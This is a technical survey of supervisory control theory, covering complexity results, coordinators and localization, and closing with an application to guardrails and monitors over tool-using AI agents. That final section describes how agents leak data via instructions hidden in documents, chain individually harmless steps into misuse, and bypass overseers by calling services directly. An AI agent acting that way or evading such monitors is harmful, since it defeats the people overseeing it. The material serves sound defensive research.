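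Each of the classes NL, P, NP and PSPACE contains the one before it. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete questions have no polynomial-time method, but no published proof had settled this by late November 2026. A proof that P and NP differ would confirm it, because PSPACE contains NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, wrote on 25 November that nobody had found one. Two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP and VNP differ. This is an algebraic counterpart of the P and NP question, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers have treated it as a warm-up since the late 1970s. According to *year in review 2025* (2025), Ryan Williams proved that any computation of t steps can run in memory of order √(t log t). It follows that for some problems, the number of steps needed is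 close to the square of the memory needed. Separating P from PSPACE would require a gap larger than every polynomial.

### The main results

In the rows on joint nonblocking, every automaton is deterministic and nonblocking on its own.

| Question | Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is one automaton nonblocking? | deterministic | NL-complete |
| Are several automata jointly nonblocking? | fixed number | NL-complete |
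| Are several automata jointly nonblocking? | any number, no shared events | nothing to check |
| Are several automata jointly nonblocking? | any number, one shared event | NP-complete |
| Are several automata jointly nonblocking? | any number, all copies of one template | PSPACE-complete |
| Are several automata jointly nonblocking? | any number, no other restriction | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a specification co-observable? | fixed number of overseers | polynomial time |
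| Is a specification co-observable? | any number of overseers | PSPACE-complete |
| Do nonblocking overseers exist whose joint behaviour lies within a given range? | partial views | undecidable |

A single automaton is easy to check because a program can find every state that leads to a marked state in time proportional to the automaton's size. Checking a fixed number of automata still takes only polynomial time, because k automata with s states each have at most s^k joint states. This may still be impractical, since ten automata with 100 states each can have 10^20 joint states.

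Without a limit on the number of automata, the question becomes PSPACE-complete. It is no harder than that because a program can search for a blocking state while storing only each automaton's current state, even though it may have to visit every joint state.

Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, show that related questions are just as hard. For example, deciding whether any supervisor can make a plant with many components follow a given specification exactly is PSPACE-complete, even for prefix-closed specifications, which can never conflict. Computing each decision only when the system needs it saves work when the plant is a single automaton, but Rohloff and Lafortune find no such saving when the plant has many components.

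### From a common string to a deadlock

The PSPACE-completeness proofs start from the automata-intersection problem, which asks whether there is a string that every automaton in a set accepts. Kozen proved in 1977 that this problem is PSPACE-complete. He showed how to build, for a computer with limited memory, a set of small automata such that the only strings they all accept are complete records of a successful run of that computer. Each automaton checks a small part of the record, so together they can represent a very long computation even though each one is simple.

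Masopust turns this into a question about blocking. Let B₁, …, B_n be the given automata, with n at least 2. The construction adds one new event, x, which all of them share:

1. In each automaton, x is possible only from the states where B_i accepts. It leads to a new state d_i.
2. Every state becomes marked except d₁.
3. The first automaton gets a second x, from d₁ to another marked state. In the other automata, no event leads out of d_i.

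Each automaton is nonblocking on its own, because the first can leave d₁ by the second x and the others have only marked states. When they run together, x can occur only if all the original automata accept the string so far. The system then enters the joint state (d₁, …, d_n), which is unmarked because d₁ is unmarked. The first automaton allows another x there but the others do not, so the system is deadlocked.

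If the original automata accept no common string, x never occurs and every reachable joint state is marked. The new system is therefore nonblocking exactly when there is no common string. The construction adds only n + 1 states, so a fast test for joint nonblocking would give a fast test for common strings, and hence for every problem in PSPACE.

Such a deadlock can take billions of events to reach. Suppose ten automata count the same event, *tick*, in cycles of length 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29, and each accepts only at the last count of its cycle. They first all accept at the same time after 6,469,693,229 ticks. With the new event added, the ten automata have only 140 states between them, but a trial run of a billion ticks would not reveal the deadlock.

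The same idea works for deadlock alone. Laštovičková and Masopust (2026), in *Verifying Nonblockingness and Deadlock-Freeness in Isomorphic Module Systems*, add an event that leads from every accepting state to a dead end. The automata can then deadlock if and only if they accept a common string. Checking only for deadlocks, and not for livelocks, therefore doesn't avoid the worst case.

### Overseers that share only a clock

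If supervisors share exactly one event, checking that they fit together is NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete. Masopust gives the example of timed models whose components share only the tick of a global clock, so they affect one another only through the number of ticks so far.

A program can jump ahead in such a system without simulating each tick. It stores the possible moves between one tick and the next as a matrix, and squaring the matrix repeatedly gives the moves over two ticks, then four, then eight. After 33 squarings, it covers more than eight billion ticks. The program can therefore quickly check a proposed number of ticks, even a huge one, but the right number may still be hard to find.

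To show that the problem can be this hard, Masopust encodes logical formulas in the tick count, with one prime number for each variable. The remainder after dividing the count by a variable's prime gives its value, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For three variables with the primes 2, 3 and 5, a count of 6 leaves the remainders 0, 0 and 1, which represent "false, false, true". A count of 8 leaves 0, 2 and 3, which don't represent an assignment. Some automata reject counts that don't represent an assignment, and others reject those that make part of the formula false. The joint system can reach a marked state only if some assignment makes the formula true. If one does, the same remainders recur every 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 ticks, so the system is nonblocking. Deciding whether a formula of this type can be true is a standard NP-complete problem.

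### Copies of one overseer

Checking a given number of components for blocking is still PSPACE-complete when they are all copies of a single template. Laštovičková and Masopust study such systems, in which each copy has its own private events and all copies share the global ones.

Two properties make blocking easier to check when the supervisors are copies of one template. If k copies can block, so can k + 1, because the extra copy can imitate one of the others. This need not hold for different supervisors, because adding a coordinator can remove a conflict. And if any number of copies can block, then some number no larger than the number of states in the template can. A designer can therefore check n copies of an n-state template to find out whether any number of copies can block.

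The check uses a smaller model that records which template states are occupied, but not by which copies. A hundred copies of a ten-state template could have 10^100 joint states, but there are only 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of occupied states. For a template with n states, Laštovičková and Masopust use this model to find the smallest number of copies at which the system blocks, in time of order n·2^n. An earlier algorithm took time of order 2^(4n). With 20 states, n·2^n is about 21 million and 2^(4n) is about 10^24.

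Partial observation adds another check. Designers may want to build one supervisor for the template and use it for any number of agents, without being more restrictive than a supervisor built for the whole system. *Deciding Relabeling Observation Consistency in Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems* (Masopust, 2026) studies one of the conditions that make this possible. Testing the condition is PSPACE-complete even for deterministic plants with four events, but takes polynomial time if the plant is deterministic and the template does not merge different unobservable events. The paper also gives a two-machine counterexample to an earlier claim that the condition always holds when the agents in each group share no events.

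### Co-observability with many overseers

Rudie and Willems's test for co-observability tracks one look-alike per overseer, so its bound grows exponentially with the number of overseers. In the send example, the bound is 4^(n+2) + 1 states for n overseers, which is 257 for two and 16,777,217 for ten.

Rohloff, Yoo and Lafortune (2003), in *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete*, proved that there is probably no way round this growth in general. They too start from the automata-intersection problem. A simple reduction of this kind needs n overseers who all control one event, *go*. They all see every letter that the automata B₁, …, B_n read. A history may also begin with one of n signals, and overseer i sees every signal except signal i. The specification has two parts:

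- After a string w with no signal before it, *go* is forbidden.
- After signal i and then w, *go* is allowed exactly when B_i accepts w.

Suppose the string w has occurred without a signal. Overseer i cannot rule out that signal i came first, so it can justify vetoing *go* only if B_i rejects w. If all the automata accept w, no overseer can justify the veto, and co-observability fails. If *go* is forbidden after a signal, every overseer that observed the signal can justify the veto. The specification is therefore co-observable exactly when the automata accept no common string.

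Each overseer in this construction has a different blind spot, but the *send* example is much simpler. If each of ten overseers sees *send* and just one of the other two events, the search can reach only 4 × 2^10 + 1 = 4,097 states, far below the bound of nearly 17 million. The search can be made smaller still. Overseers with the same view have the same look-alikes, so the test needs only one look-alike for each distinct view. These ten overseers have only two distinct views, so the bound returns to 257. The bound grows with the number of distinct views, so adding identical overseers as backups doesn't increase it.

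Rohloff and colleagues obtain the same result for other versions of co-observability, and for deciding whether decentralized supervisors exist that enforce a specification exactly.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

If designers accept any behaviour between a required minimum and a permitted maximum, and only safety matters, Rudie and Wonham's method can determine whether suitable overseers exist by testing only the smallest enforceable language that contains the minimum.

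This method fails once the overseers must also keep the system nonblocking. The smallest language may block while a larger one does not, because allowing more events can open a way to finish. The range can contain infinitely many candidates, with no single one whose failure rules out the rest. Lamouchi and Thistle, and separately Tripakis, showed that problems of this type are undecidable. Yin's theorem on exclusive-or is another undecidability result. Unlike the PSPACE results, none of these depends on an unproved assumption about P. Komenda and Masopust, whose 2015 paper cites two of the earlier proofs, instead look for a part of the specification that the overseers can enforce if they communicate.

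Modified observation consistency is a condition under which supervisors with partial views, designed for separate components, together allow as much as the best central supervisor. Roughly, it requires that when two histories look alike at the level of the shared events, every detailed version of the first has a matching detailed version of the second that looks the same to the overseers. Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026), in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a plant meets this condition, even with only five events. According to the paper's acknowledgements, two AI systems, Claude and Codex, independently suggested the mathematical tool behind the proofs.

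A program can still check any single candidate counterexample. Checking them one by one would eventually find a violation if there were one, but if the condition held, the search would never end. Miao and colleagues also identify a class of plants for which the question is decidable, though PSPACE-complete. In these plants, every loop contains at least one event from the shared set.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

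A PSPACE-completeness proof shows that no method is fast on every input, unless P equals PSPACE, but it doesn't show that any particular system is hard to check. The hard cases in these proofs are automata built to imitate an arbitrary computer, and there is little reason to expect a factory or a set of monitors to resemble them closely. Masopust makes a similar point and cites a program by Malik that simply enumerates states and could handle several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers.

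A polynomial-time method can still be impractical. The co-observability test takes polynomial time for a fixed number of overseers, but if four overseers share a plant and a specification with 1,000 states each, the bound is about 1,000^6 = 10^18 states, which is too many for a computer to search one at a time.

### Checking a system in pieces

Compositional checking tries to avoid building the full joint model. Flordal and Malik (2006), in *Modular Nonblocking Verification Using Conflict Equivalence*, apply it to nonblocking as follows:

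1. Simplify each automaton.
2. Combine a few of them.
3. Hide the events that no automaton outside the combination uses.
4. Simplify the result, and repeat until one automaton is left.

A simplification is safe if it preserves conflict equivalence, which means that any other automaton conflicts with the simplified version exactly when it conflicts with the original. For example, the program can merge two states if the system reaches them in the same ways and the same events are possible next. It can also replace everything that follows an unavoidable conflict with a single dead end. Hiding events helps because it makes more states look the same from outside.

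Flordal and Malik tested the method on an ordinary desktop computer with 512 MB of memory. Some of their results were:

| Model | Automata | Joint states | Largest automaton built | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guided vehicles | 16 | 2.6 × 10^7 | 413 states | 0.5 s | nonblocking |
| car central locking | 65 | 4.5 × 10^10 | 1,897 states | 5.0 s | nonblocking |
| central locking, blocking variant | 64 | 6.3 × 10^10 | 11 states | 0.13 s | blocking |
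| metal-processing cell | 67 | 3.0 × 10^11 | 810 states | 5.4 s | nonblocking |
| 1,024 dining philosophers | 2,048 | 8.5 × 10^674 | 35 states | 41 s | blocking |
| transfer line with 512 cells | 2,560 | 5.8 × 10^924 | 24 states | 3.3 min | nonblocking |

The dining philosophers problem is a standard deadlock puzzle, similar to the three subtasks that share three locks. Blocking variants often took less time to check because the program can stop as soon as an intermediate automaton has no marked states.

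The last two rows are less impressive than their state counts suggest, because these models repeat one small pattern many times and the program solves nearly the same problem each time. The industrial models are better evidence, and their largest intermediate automaton had at most a few thousand states. The times are somewhat optimistic, since Flordal and Malik switched to another order of combination when the usual one did much worse. They also describe the time for the repetitive models as growing roughly in line with their size. That fits the philosophers, but quadrupling the transfer line from 128 cells to 512 made the time about 35 times as long, from 5.7 seconds to 3.3 minutes.

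The simplifications also depend on how the components interact. In some control programs, an urgent event prevents less urgent ones. Tang (2024), in *Formal Verification in Automated Manufacturing*, explains that this changes how the automata synchronise, so the existing methods need review and adjustment before they apply to such programs.

*Incremental Verification of Co-observability in Discrete-event Systems* (Liu, Leduc and colleagues, 2014) uses counterexamples to choose which components to include when checking co-observability. The algorithm starts with one part of the specification and no model of the plant. If it finds a counterexample, it looks for another component that rules the counterexample out, adds that component and checks again. If no component rules it out, the whole specification is not co-observable.

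Their example is a protocol in which a sender transmits data over an unreliable channel to a receiver, who prints it. There are two overseers, one at each end. One part of the specification requires fetching and printing to alternate, so that nothing is lost or printed twice. Checking this part produced three counterexamples in turn:

- The receiver's overseer cannot tell whether the sender has fetched any data, so it cannot justify a veto on printing at the start. The receiver's own specification rules this out by requiring data to arrive before printing.
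- The sender's overseer cannot tell whether the receiver has printed the last item, so it cannot justify a veto on fetching another. The sender's specification rules this out.
- An acknowledgement reaches the sender although the receiver never sent one. The model of the channel rules this out.

With those three components added, the check succeeded. The largest step used four of the system's six automata, a modest reduction, and Liu and colleagues report no running times. The method is therefore much less well tested than compositional checking for conflict.

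Designing supervisors in pieces can save more computing time. In a case study of the patient table of an MRI scanner, Komenda and Masopust computed separate supervisors for four specifications in 0.01, 0.03, 2.66 and 2.72 seconds. Computing a single central supervisor took about 4,006 seconds. They also tried to compute the supervisor for the user-interface specification from a joint model of all four components, but the program ran out of memory after an hour and five minutes. They confirmed that the separate supervisors together behaved exactly like the central one.

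*Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) also compares compositional and central design, using benchmark problems such as air traffic, a transfer line and the cat and mouse. The problems have up to nine interacting components and a size setting of up to nine for each. Nine components with nine states each can have 9^9, or about 387 million, joint states. In the air-traffic problems, a controller exists only if the number of components does not exceed the size setting, so adding one component can make the problem impossible for any algorithm to solve.

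## Coordinators, shared information and design rules that prevent conflict

When a check reveals that overseers conflict or lack information, designers can fix the problem in several ways. Most of these make the overseers less independent of one another.

### Coordinators

Designers can build a coordinator, the added supervisor that keeps the others out of conflict, from a joint model of the plant and the existing supervisors:

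1. Remove every joint state from which the system can no longer finish.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.
3. Veto each controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a removed one.

The two-lock conflict has one stuck state, in which subtask X holds only lock A and subtask Y holds only lock B. A coordinator with three states can keep the system out of it.

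| Coordinator's state | When it enters this state | What it vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| nobody halfway | at the start, or when a subtask takes its second lock | nothing |
| X halfway | when X takes A | Y taking B |
| Y halfway | when Y takes B | X taking A |

Once X holds both locks, the coordinator does not need to intervene, because the lock supervisors prevent Y from taking either one. If no supervisor could stop X from taking A, the second step would also remove the state in which Y holds B and X has not started. Y would then have to wait until X had finished.

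The supervisor for lock A only has to track who holds A, and the supervisor for lock B only has to track who holds B. The coordinator has to track both, because the danger comes from a combination of the two. Coordinators can therefore need a lot of computation and memory. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, note that a suitable coordinator makes a conflicting set of supervisors nonblocking and as permissive as the best central design. But computing it can require the joint model that modular design was meant to avoid. Wonham and colleagues warn that global coordination may again be infeasible to compute, and Komenda and Masopust find that their own coordinator may need memory exponential in the number of supervisors.

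Coordinating in levels can reduce the computation. Designers group the supervisors into clusters, add a coordinator to each cluster that needs one, and replace each cluster with a smaller abstract model. They then treat these models as the supervisors of the next level. Wonham and colleagues report that researchers demonstrated such a method on a benchmark production cell with about 10^8 states.

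The result depends on how the supervisors are grouped. Grouping them whenever they share an event often produces clusters that are too large, and nobody has a general method for choosing a good fixed order. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* automates the grouping. For each pair of specifications, the algorithm counts the plant components that share events with both. It turns these counts into probabilities for a random walk between specifications, then repeatedly strengthens the likely steps and weakens the unlikely ones until clusters emerge. A single parameter adjusts the size of the clusters.

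The abstract models must also have the observer property, which means the real system can always produce, from its current state, any continuation that the abstract model allows. Suppose a component commits to either email or upload, and the abstraction hides that choice. The abstract model still allows both, so a coordinator might veto email to avoid a conflict after the component has ruled out upload.

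### Coordinating filters

In *Modular Supervisory Control with Equivalence-Based Conflict Resolution*, Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune use a smaller model that preserves conflicts but need not have the observer property. They call the resulting coordinators filters. Their procedure follows Flordal and Malik's compositional check, but starts with a supervisor for each specification, together with the part of the plant that the specification concerns. As the program simplifies and combines these parts one at a time, the designer adds a filter whenever a combination blocks.

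Each filter must make the current combination nonblocking and must never disable an uncontrollable event or restrict a hidden event. Hill and colleagues prove that the original supervisors and the filters then together satisfy all the specifications without blocking. The proof relies on conflict equivalence, which the simplifications preserve.

After the program merges states, the same sequence of events can lead to two different states of the smaller model, and a filter has to make one decision that suits both. Earlier methods for constructing such a filter took exponential time. Hill and colleagues let the filter's decisions depend only on the model's possible current states. Their method takes polynomial time but can make the filter stricter than necessary.

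The method was tested on a model of a factory with six machines and five buffers, with one supervisor per buffer to prevent overflow and underflow. The first three supervisors ran together without blocking, but adding the fourth caused a conflict. One filter resolved it, and the fifth supervisor caused no further conflict. The largest model needed had 136 states, compared with 13,248 for all the machines and buffers together. However, the factory could process only five pieces at a time, while a central supervisor would have allowed six.

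A filter can also turn out empty, meaning it allows nothing. Designers can then try hiding fewer events or adding the supervisors in a different order.

### Reporting events

Overseers that lack information can report events to one another. In the send example, rule A fails co-observability because neither overseer sees both *read* and *connect*. If overseer 1 reports *read* to overseer 2 as soon as it happens, overseer 2 knows about all three events and can veto *send* exactly when rule A requires it. Reporting *connect* to overseer 1 would work equally well.

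One report is therefore enough, but it makes overseer 2 a central supervisor and reduces overseer 1 to a sensor whose veto is never needed.

Komenda and Masopust turn this into a general method. They choose the reported events so that the specification K splits into local rules, one for each overseer. The condition is called separability:

K = P₁(K) ∥ … ∥ P_n(K),

where P_i keeps the events that overseer i either sees or receives in reports. Without reports, rule A fails this condition for the same reason that it fails co-observability. Once overseer 2 receives reports of *read*, P₂(K) is K itself and the condition holds.

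The method then computes each overseer's supervisor from that overseer's local rule and view of the plant. In the simplest case, the overseers' views together cover every event, and co-observability follows. This is because an event that breaks the common rule must break at least one local rule, and the overseer responsible for that rule knows about every event in it. The method assumes that an overseer who sees a controllable event can also stop it, if necessary by asking another overseer to do so.

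The resulting behaviour obeys the specification K and is controllable and co-observable, provided that the supervisors do not conflict. Supervisors for prefix-closed rules never conflict, but those for other rules may still need a coordinator. The resulting behaviour can also be stricter than K requires.

A suitable set of reports always exists, since the overseers could report everything. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but an algorithm can find an acceptable one in polynomial time. Reporting only within groups can reduce traffic. In one of Komenda and Masopust's examples, four overseers see the events {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, f} and {d, f}. If all four must receive the same set of shared events, the smallest suitable set is {a, c, e, f}, and the overseers need ten additional event feeds between them. If only the first pair shares *a* and only the second pair shares *c*, four additional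 feeds are enough.

In *A Bridge between Decentralized and Coordination Control*, Komenda and Masopust route the reports through a single coordinator. Their 2014 paper, *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control*, gives each group its own coordinator.

Reports must also arrive in time. In another of their examples, the plant is allowed to produce c after "ab" but not after "ba". Supervisor 1 sees only a and c, supervisor 2 sees only b and d, and only supervisor 1 can stop c. Supervisor 2 can solve the problem by reporting b to supervisor 1, provided each report arrives immediately. If the supervisors compared records only afterwards, they would find one a and one b in either case and could not tell which came first.

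Under rule A, if a report arrived late, the agent could read, connect and send before overseer 2 learned of the *read*. Wonham and colleagues note that the general problem of control by several supervisors with communication delays is undecidable. They consider communication protocols extremely difficult to design even without delays, because what the supervisors tell one another affects what they disable, and vice versa.

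### Central design with local execution

Another way to avoid conflict is to design one correct supervisor and then divide it. Cai and Wonham introduced this method, called supervisor localization, in 2010. For each component of the plant, an algorithm merges the central supervisor's states that the component's controller does not need to distinguish. The resulting controller can disable only that component's events. The algorithm also determines which events the controller must observe, including those of other components, so designers don't have to choose a communication pattern in advance.

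The local controllers together allow exactly what the central supervisor allows, so if that supervisor is nonblocking and as permissive as possible, they are too. Cai and Wonham (2013), in *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures*, prove this equivalence for a more compact type of model intended for very large systems, and apply it to a semiconductor manufacturing system.

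In the two-lock example, a central supervisor lets the subtasks run only one after the other, so each subtask's controller needs just two states. X's controller blocks X from taking lock A from the moment Y takes lock B until Y finishes, and Y's controller does the same with the roles exchanged. Each controller observes only two events, both from the other subtask. The lock supervisors and the coordinator are no longer needed.

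However, designers must first compute a correct supervisor for the whole system. If that takes too much computation, they can start from separate supervisors and coordinators and localize each one. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Zhang, Cai and Wonham, 2015) extends both methods to plants with unobservable events. Local controllers may also need to observe many events. *Localization of DES Supervisory Control with Event Reduction* (2017) proposes a procedure that reduces this number and hence the communication between controllers.

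Localized controllers are also harder to change. Suppose someone replaces Y's controller with one that lets Y start at any time. X takes A, and Y then takes B. X's controller restricts only X's first step, so X can take B as well, and both subtasks hold the same lock. X's controller was correct only in combination with Y's old one.

With independently designed supervisors, a similar change does less damage. If someone removes the coordinator's veto on Y, the subtasks can deadlock, but the supervisor for lock B still prevents both from holding it at once. Changing one supervisor cannot break a rule that another enforces, but it can create a new conflict, so the designer has to repeat the check for blocking. After a change to a localized controller, the designer also has to recheck every rule, or recompute the central supervisor and divide it again.

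### Structural conditions

Some systems have a structure that prevents conflict. In the simplest case, the components share no events and each rule concerns only one component.

Goorden and colleagues allow rules that connect components if designers follow a fixed format. In this format, components share no events, and each rule allows an event only when the states of other components meet a certain condition. For example, a gate may open only when a sensor is on. Engineers of safety-critical infrastructure often write requirements this way already.

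The designers then draw a graph with the components as nodes and the requirements as links from one component to another. If the graph has no cycles and the models meet a few further conditions on their form, the requirements can serve as supervisors without synthesis. Together they are nonblocking and as permissive as the best central supervisor. If the graph has cycles, only the parts of the system on those cycles need synthesis.

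This graph would show the two-lock conflict as a cycle, because whether X may take B depends on Y, and whether Y may take A depends on X. Some systems with cycles don't block, so a cycle is only a warning. The method suits loosely connected components, and Goorden and colleagues acknowledge that some well-known examples are hard to express in their format.

When components share events, separately designed supervisors can be too cautious. Suppose an alarm sounds only if a heater is on and a detector is armed. Both components share the uncontrollable event *alarm*, which must never happen. A central supervisor can allow either *heat* or *arm*, and then veto the other. A supervisor designed from the heater's model alone has to assume that the detector may be armed, so it always vetoes *heat*. For the same reason, the detector's supervisor always vetoes *arm*, and nothing can happen.

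Lee and Wong's mutual controllability condition excludes such cases. It requires that whenever one component may produce an uncontrollable shared event, the other components that share the event can take part in it. The detector violates this condition because it cannot take part in *alarm* before it is armed. The condition always holds if every shared event is controllable. If supervisors could block *alarm* itself, they could allow both *heat* and *arm*.

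Komenda and Masopust, in their 2023 paper, extend this result to supervisors with partial views. Suppose the specification splits into one local rule per component. The local supervisors then match the best global one if

- they do not conflict,
- each component can still do everything in the joint system that it can do alone, and
- every shared event is both controllable and observable.

"Best" here means the largest part of the specification that is controllable and normal. Hiding a shared event can make a local supervisor more restrictive than necessary. In one of their counterexamples, the global supervisor can allow the whole specification, while one local supervisor can allow nothing.

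Real specifications often do not split this way. Komenda and Masopust then add events to the local views until the specification splits, as in their earlier method, and require the added events to be observable too. In the MRI patient table, one specification contained ten events, but the supervisors had to observe 16. However, the nine local supervisors had 3,334 states in total, compared with 68,672 for the central one.

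### The cost in independence

Designers use separate overseers partly so that they can build, change or lose one without disturbing the rest. Each remedy for conflict between overseers takes away some of this independence.

| Remedy | What the overseers come to share | What can happen if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| coordinator | a supervisor that follows all of them | the system may block, but each overseer still enforces its own rule |
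| reporting events | information while the system runs | an overseer may let a forbidden event through |
| localization | one central design | controllers that no longer match may break a rule |
| structural conditions | a format for components and rules | the guarantee lapses, and designers must check for conflict again |

Structural conditions interfere least while the system runs, but designers have to agree on them in advance, and the plant has to be suitable. Reporting reduces the overseers' independence more than one might expect from the small number of messages. If overseer 2 relies on reports of *read* to enforce rule A and a report goes missing, overseer 2 has no reason to veto the *send* that follows. If it can detect that the connection has failed, it can fall back on the compromise of vetoing every *send* after *connect*, which blocks some sends unnecessarily.

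## Several monitors, filters and reviewers over one AI agent

An AI agent that calls tools fits the basic model fairly well. The agent, its tools and their surroundings are the plant, and the events are what the agent does and what happens to it. Gu and Zhu treat the agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable because software around the agent can block them. Tool results, incoming messages, human decisions and incidents such as outages are uncontrollable. A run counts as finished when the agent completes the task, stops without acting, or hands the task to a person.

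In this model, a human reviewer who can veto an action is an overseer. The reviewer's decision is also an uncontrollable event for the other overseers, so they have to be designed to work whatever the reviewer decides.

### How guardrails combine their verdicts

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's actions, and several current guardrails use the conjunctive rule. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) runs all the checks that apply to an event in parallel. Each check can block the event, ask the user to confirm it, give the agent feedback, or allow it, and the strictest verdict takes effect. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, this reduced successful attacks by 71.5 to 86.3 percent. The experiments measure how often attacks and harmless tasks succeed, so a case where the checks jointly left an agent with no way to finish would appear only as a failed task.

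In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) also let any denial override an approval. Their system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. One of their rules, like rule A in the send example, forbids a combination. It blocks an external email that depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. FORGE is a central supervisor because it tracks both conditions, so it can enforce this rule exactly. In five trials of an attack that hid instructions in a document, an agent with only a warning in its prompt leaked the data every time, while an agent under FORGE never did.

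*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between three monitors, one for locations, one for the order and timing of events, and one for the content of text. In its example, an agent plans a medical evacuation flight. The agent obtains the protective medical marking for the aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition. Each step is acceptable alone, but crossing the line would then misuse the marking. No single monitor has enough information to justify a veto, so the framework has to combine their findings. In simulations, the three monitors together stopped every attack with no observed false blocks, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through.

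In each of these systems, one team designed the checks to work together. The results on modular control concern rules that people write separately, and these experiments don't test that case.

### Approvals that run out

In their October 2026 paper, Gu and Zhu work out the mapping in detail for a single supervisor. They model the agent's situation with a Petri net, which consists of places that hold marks and transitions that move them. These marks are unrelated to marked states. A transition can occur only if its input places hold enough marks. When it occurs, it removes those marks and adds marks to its output places. A mark can stand for an approval, a unit of budget or a free lock, and the number of marks in each place gives the state of the system.

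Suppose that each approval adds a mark to a place and each deployment removes one. Since a place can't hold fewer than zero marks, every possible history satisfies

deployments ≤ approvals + marks at the start.

This follows from the structure of the net, so there is no need to search its states. By contrast, a program that only checks whether a flag is set to "approved" can accept the same approval repeatedly. For each condition, the modeller decides whether an action uses it up or only tests it. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved file, so the agent cannot use the approval for a different file.

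No finite automaton can enforce this rule for an unlimited number of approvals, because it would have to keep count of the unspent ones. The net needs only one extra place to do so. That place guarantees that the agent obeys the rule, but a budget can still run out before the task is finished. Gu and Zhu therefore compute a safe and nonblocking supervisor by removing states step by step, as designers do for a coordinator. To do this, they assume that the net has finitely many reachable states.

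Separate overseers can also conflict when approvals are single-use. Suppose overseer 1 requires a new approval for every attempted payment, and overseer 2 lets the agent request approval only once per task, to save the reviewer's time. If the bank rejects the first payment, overseer 1 vetoes a second attempt without a new approval, and overseer 2 vetoes the request for one. The agent could still finish under either overseer alone. Overseer 1's rule is realistic because in the system described in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), each attempt to change data uses up the user's confirmation, so a retry needs a new one.

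### The release agent

Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a change, runs tests and a security scan in either order, gets a reviewer's approval and starts the rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze.

In the first design, a release goes live as soon as its rollout is complete. The deployment infrastructure completes the rollout by itself, so completion is uncontrollable. If an incident occurs after the rollout starts but before it completes, the release will go live during the freeze. The only safe policy is to veto the start of every rollout, so the agent never releases anything. If test results and the reviewer's decision are uncontrollable too, no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking, because the reviewer may grant an approval that the agent can never use.

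More overseers would not help, since they could only add vetoes. Gu and Zhu instead change the plant by splitting the rollout into two phases. The infrastructure first prepares the release, and the agent then makes it live with a separate *publish* step. If a freeze begins between the two steps, the supervisor vetoes *publish* until the freeze ends. The new model has 32 reachable states, and the supervisor has to exclude only the two in which a release went live during a freeze.

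The result depends on classifying events correctly. When Gu and Zhu treat completion as controllable, the same computation produces a supervisor that allows releases in the one-phase design. In practice, that supervisor would rely on a veto it doesn't have.

### Actions that bypass the overseers

A supervisor that is safe in the model also keeps the running system safe if four assumptions hold. Gu and Zhu show that none of them can be dropped:

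1. **The model starts in the right state.** Otherwise it might contain an approval that nobody gave.
2. **The model follows each real step correctly.** Otherwise the software might record the deletion of a live database as the deletion of a test copy.
3. **Every state that the model treats as safe really is safe.** This fails if, for example, the modeller forgets to forbid the states that follow a leaked password.
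4. **Every consequential action and every external event goes through the supervisor.** This fails if the agent can call the deployment service directly, or if nobody reports an incident.

Designers can enforce part of the fourth assumption by isolating the agent and keeping passwords out of its reach, but these measures can't ensure that incidents are reported. Gu and Zhu's supervisor stops admitting actions when it receives an event that doesn't fit the model, but an event it never receives can't trigger that response.

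Some agents are also only partly accessible. Kachuee and colleagues consider systems that include agents from other companies, which exchange messages with the rest of the system but do not expose their tool calls. In supervisory control theory, those tool calls are unobservable and uncontrollable. Some attacks need no tool call. In one of the travel tasks that Yu and colleagues tested, the attacker only wanted to change what the agent told the user, so a guardrail that checks tool calls would have no event to veto.

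### Free text, data and shell commands

The basic theory assumes a finite list of events. An agent that writes shell commands does not easily fit this assumption, because a command's text may not reveal its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive file over it, and runs the same upload command again. Only the first upload is acceptable.

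The Tether system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It observes what the command does, translates this into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", and makes the effects real only if the rules allow them. When Tether can't determine whether data flowed from one file to another, it assumes that it did. This causes some false blocks but avoids missing the kinds of flow that it tracks. On two benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3 and 5.0 percent of harmless runs. The scope excluded attacks through systems that Tether does not trace in detail, such as databases, and attacks that depend purely on the meaning of a text.

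*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert each event into a record with eight fields, including the action, the data and the recipient, then applies fixed rules to the record. The rules' guarantees don't cover the conversion. If the language model gives a harmful event and a harmless one the same record, both get the same verdict.

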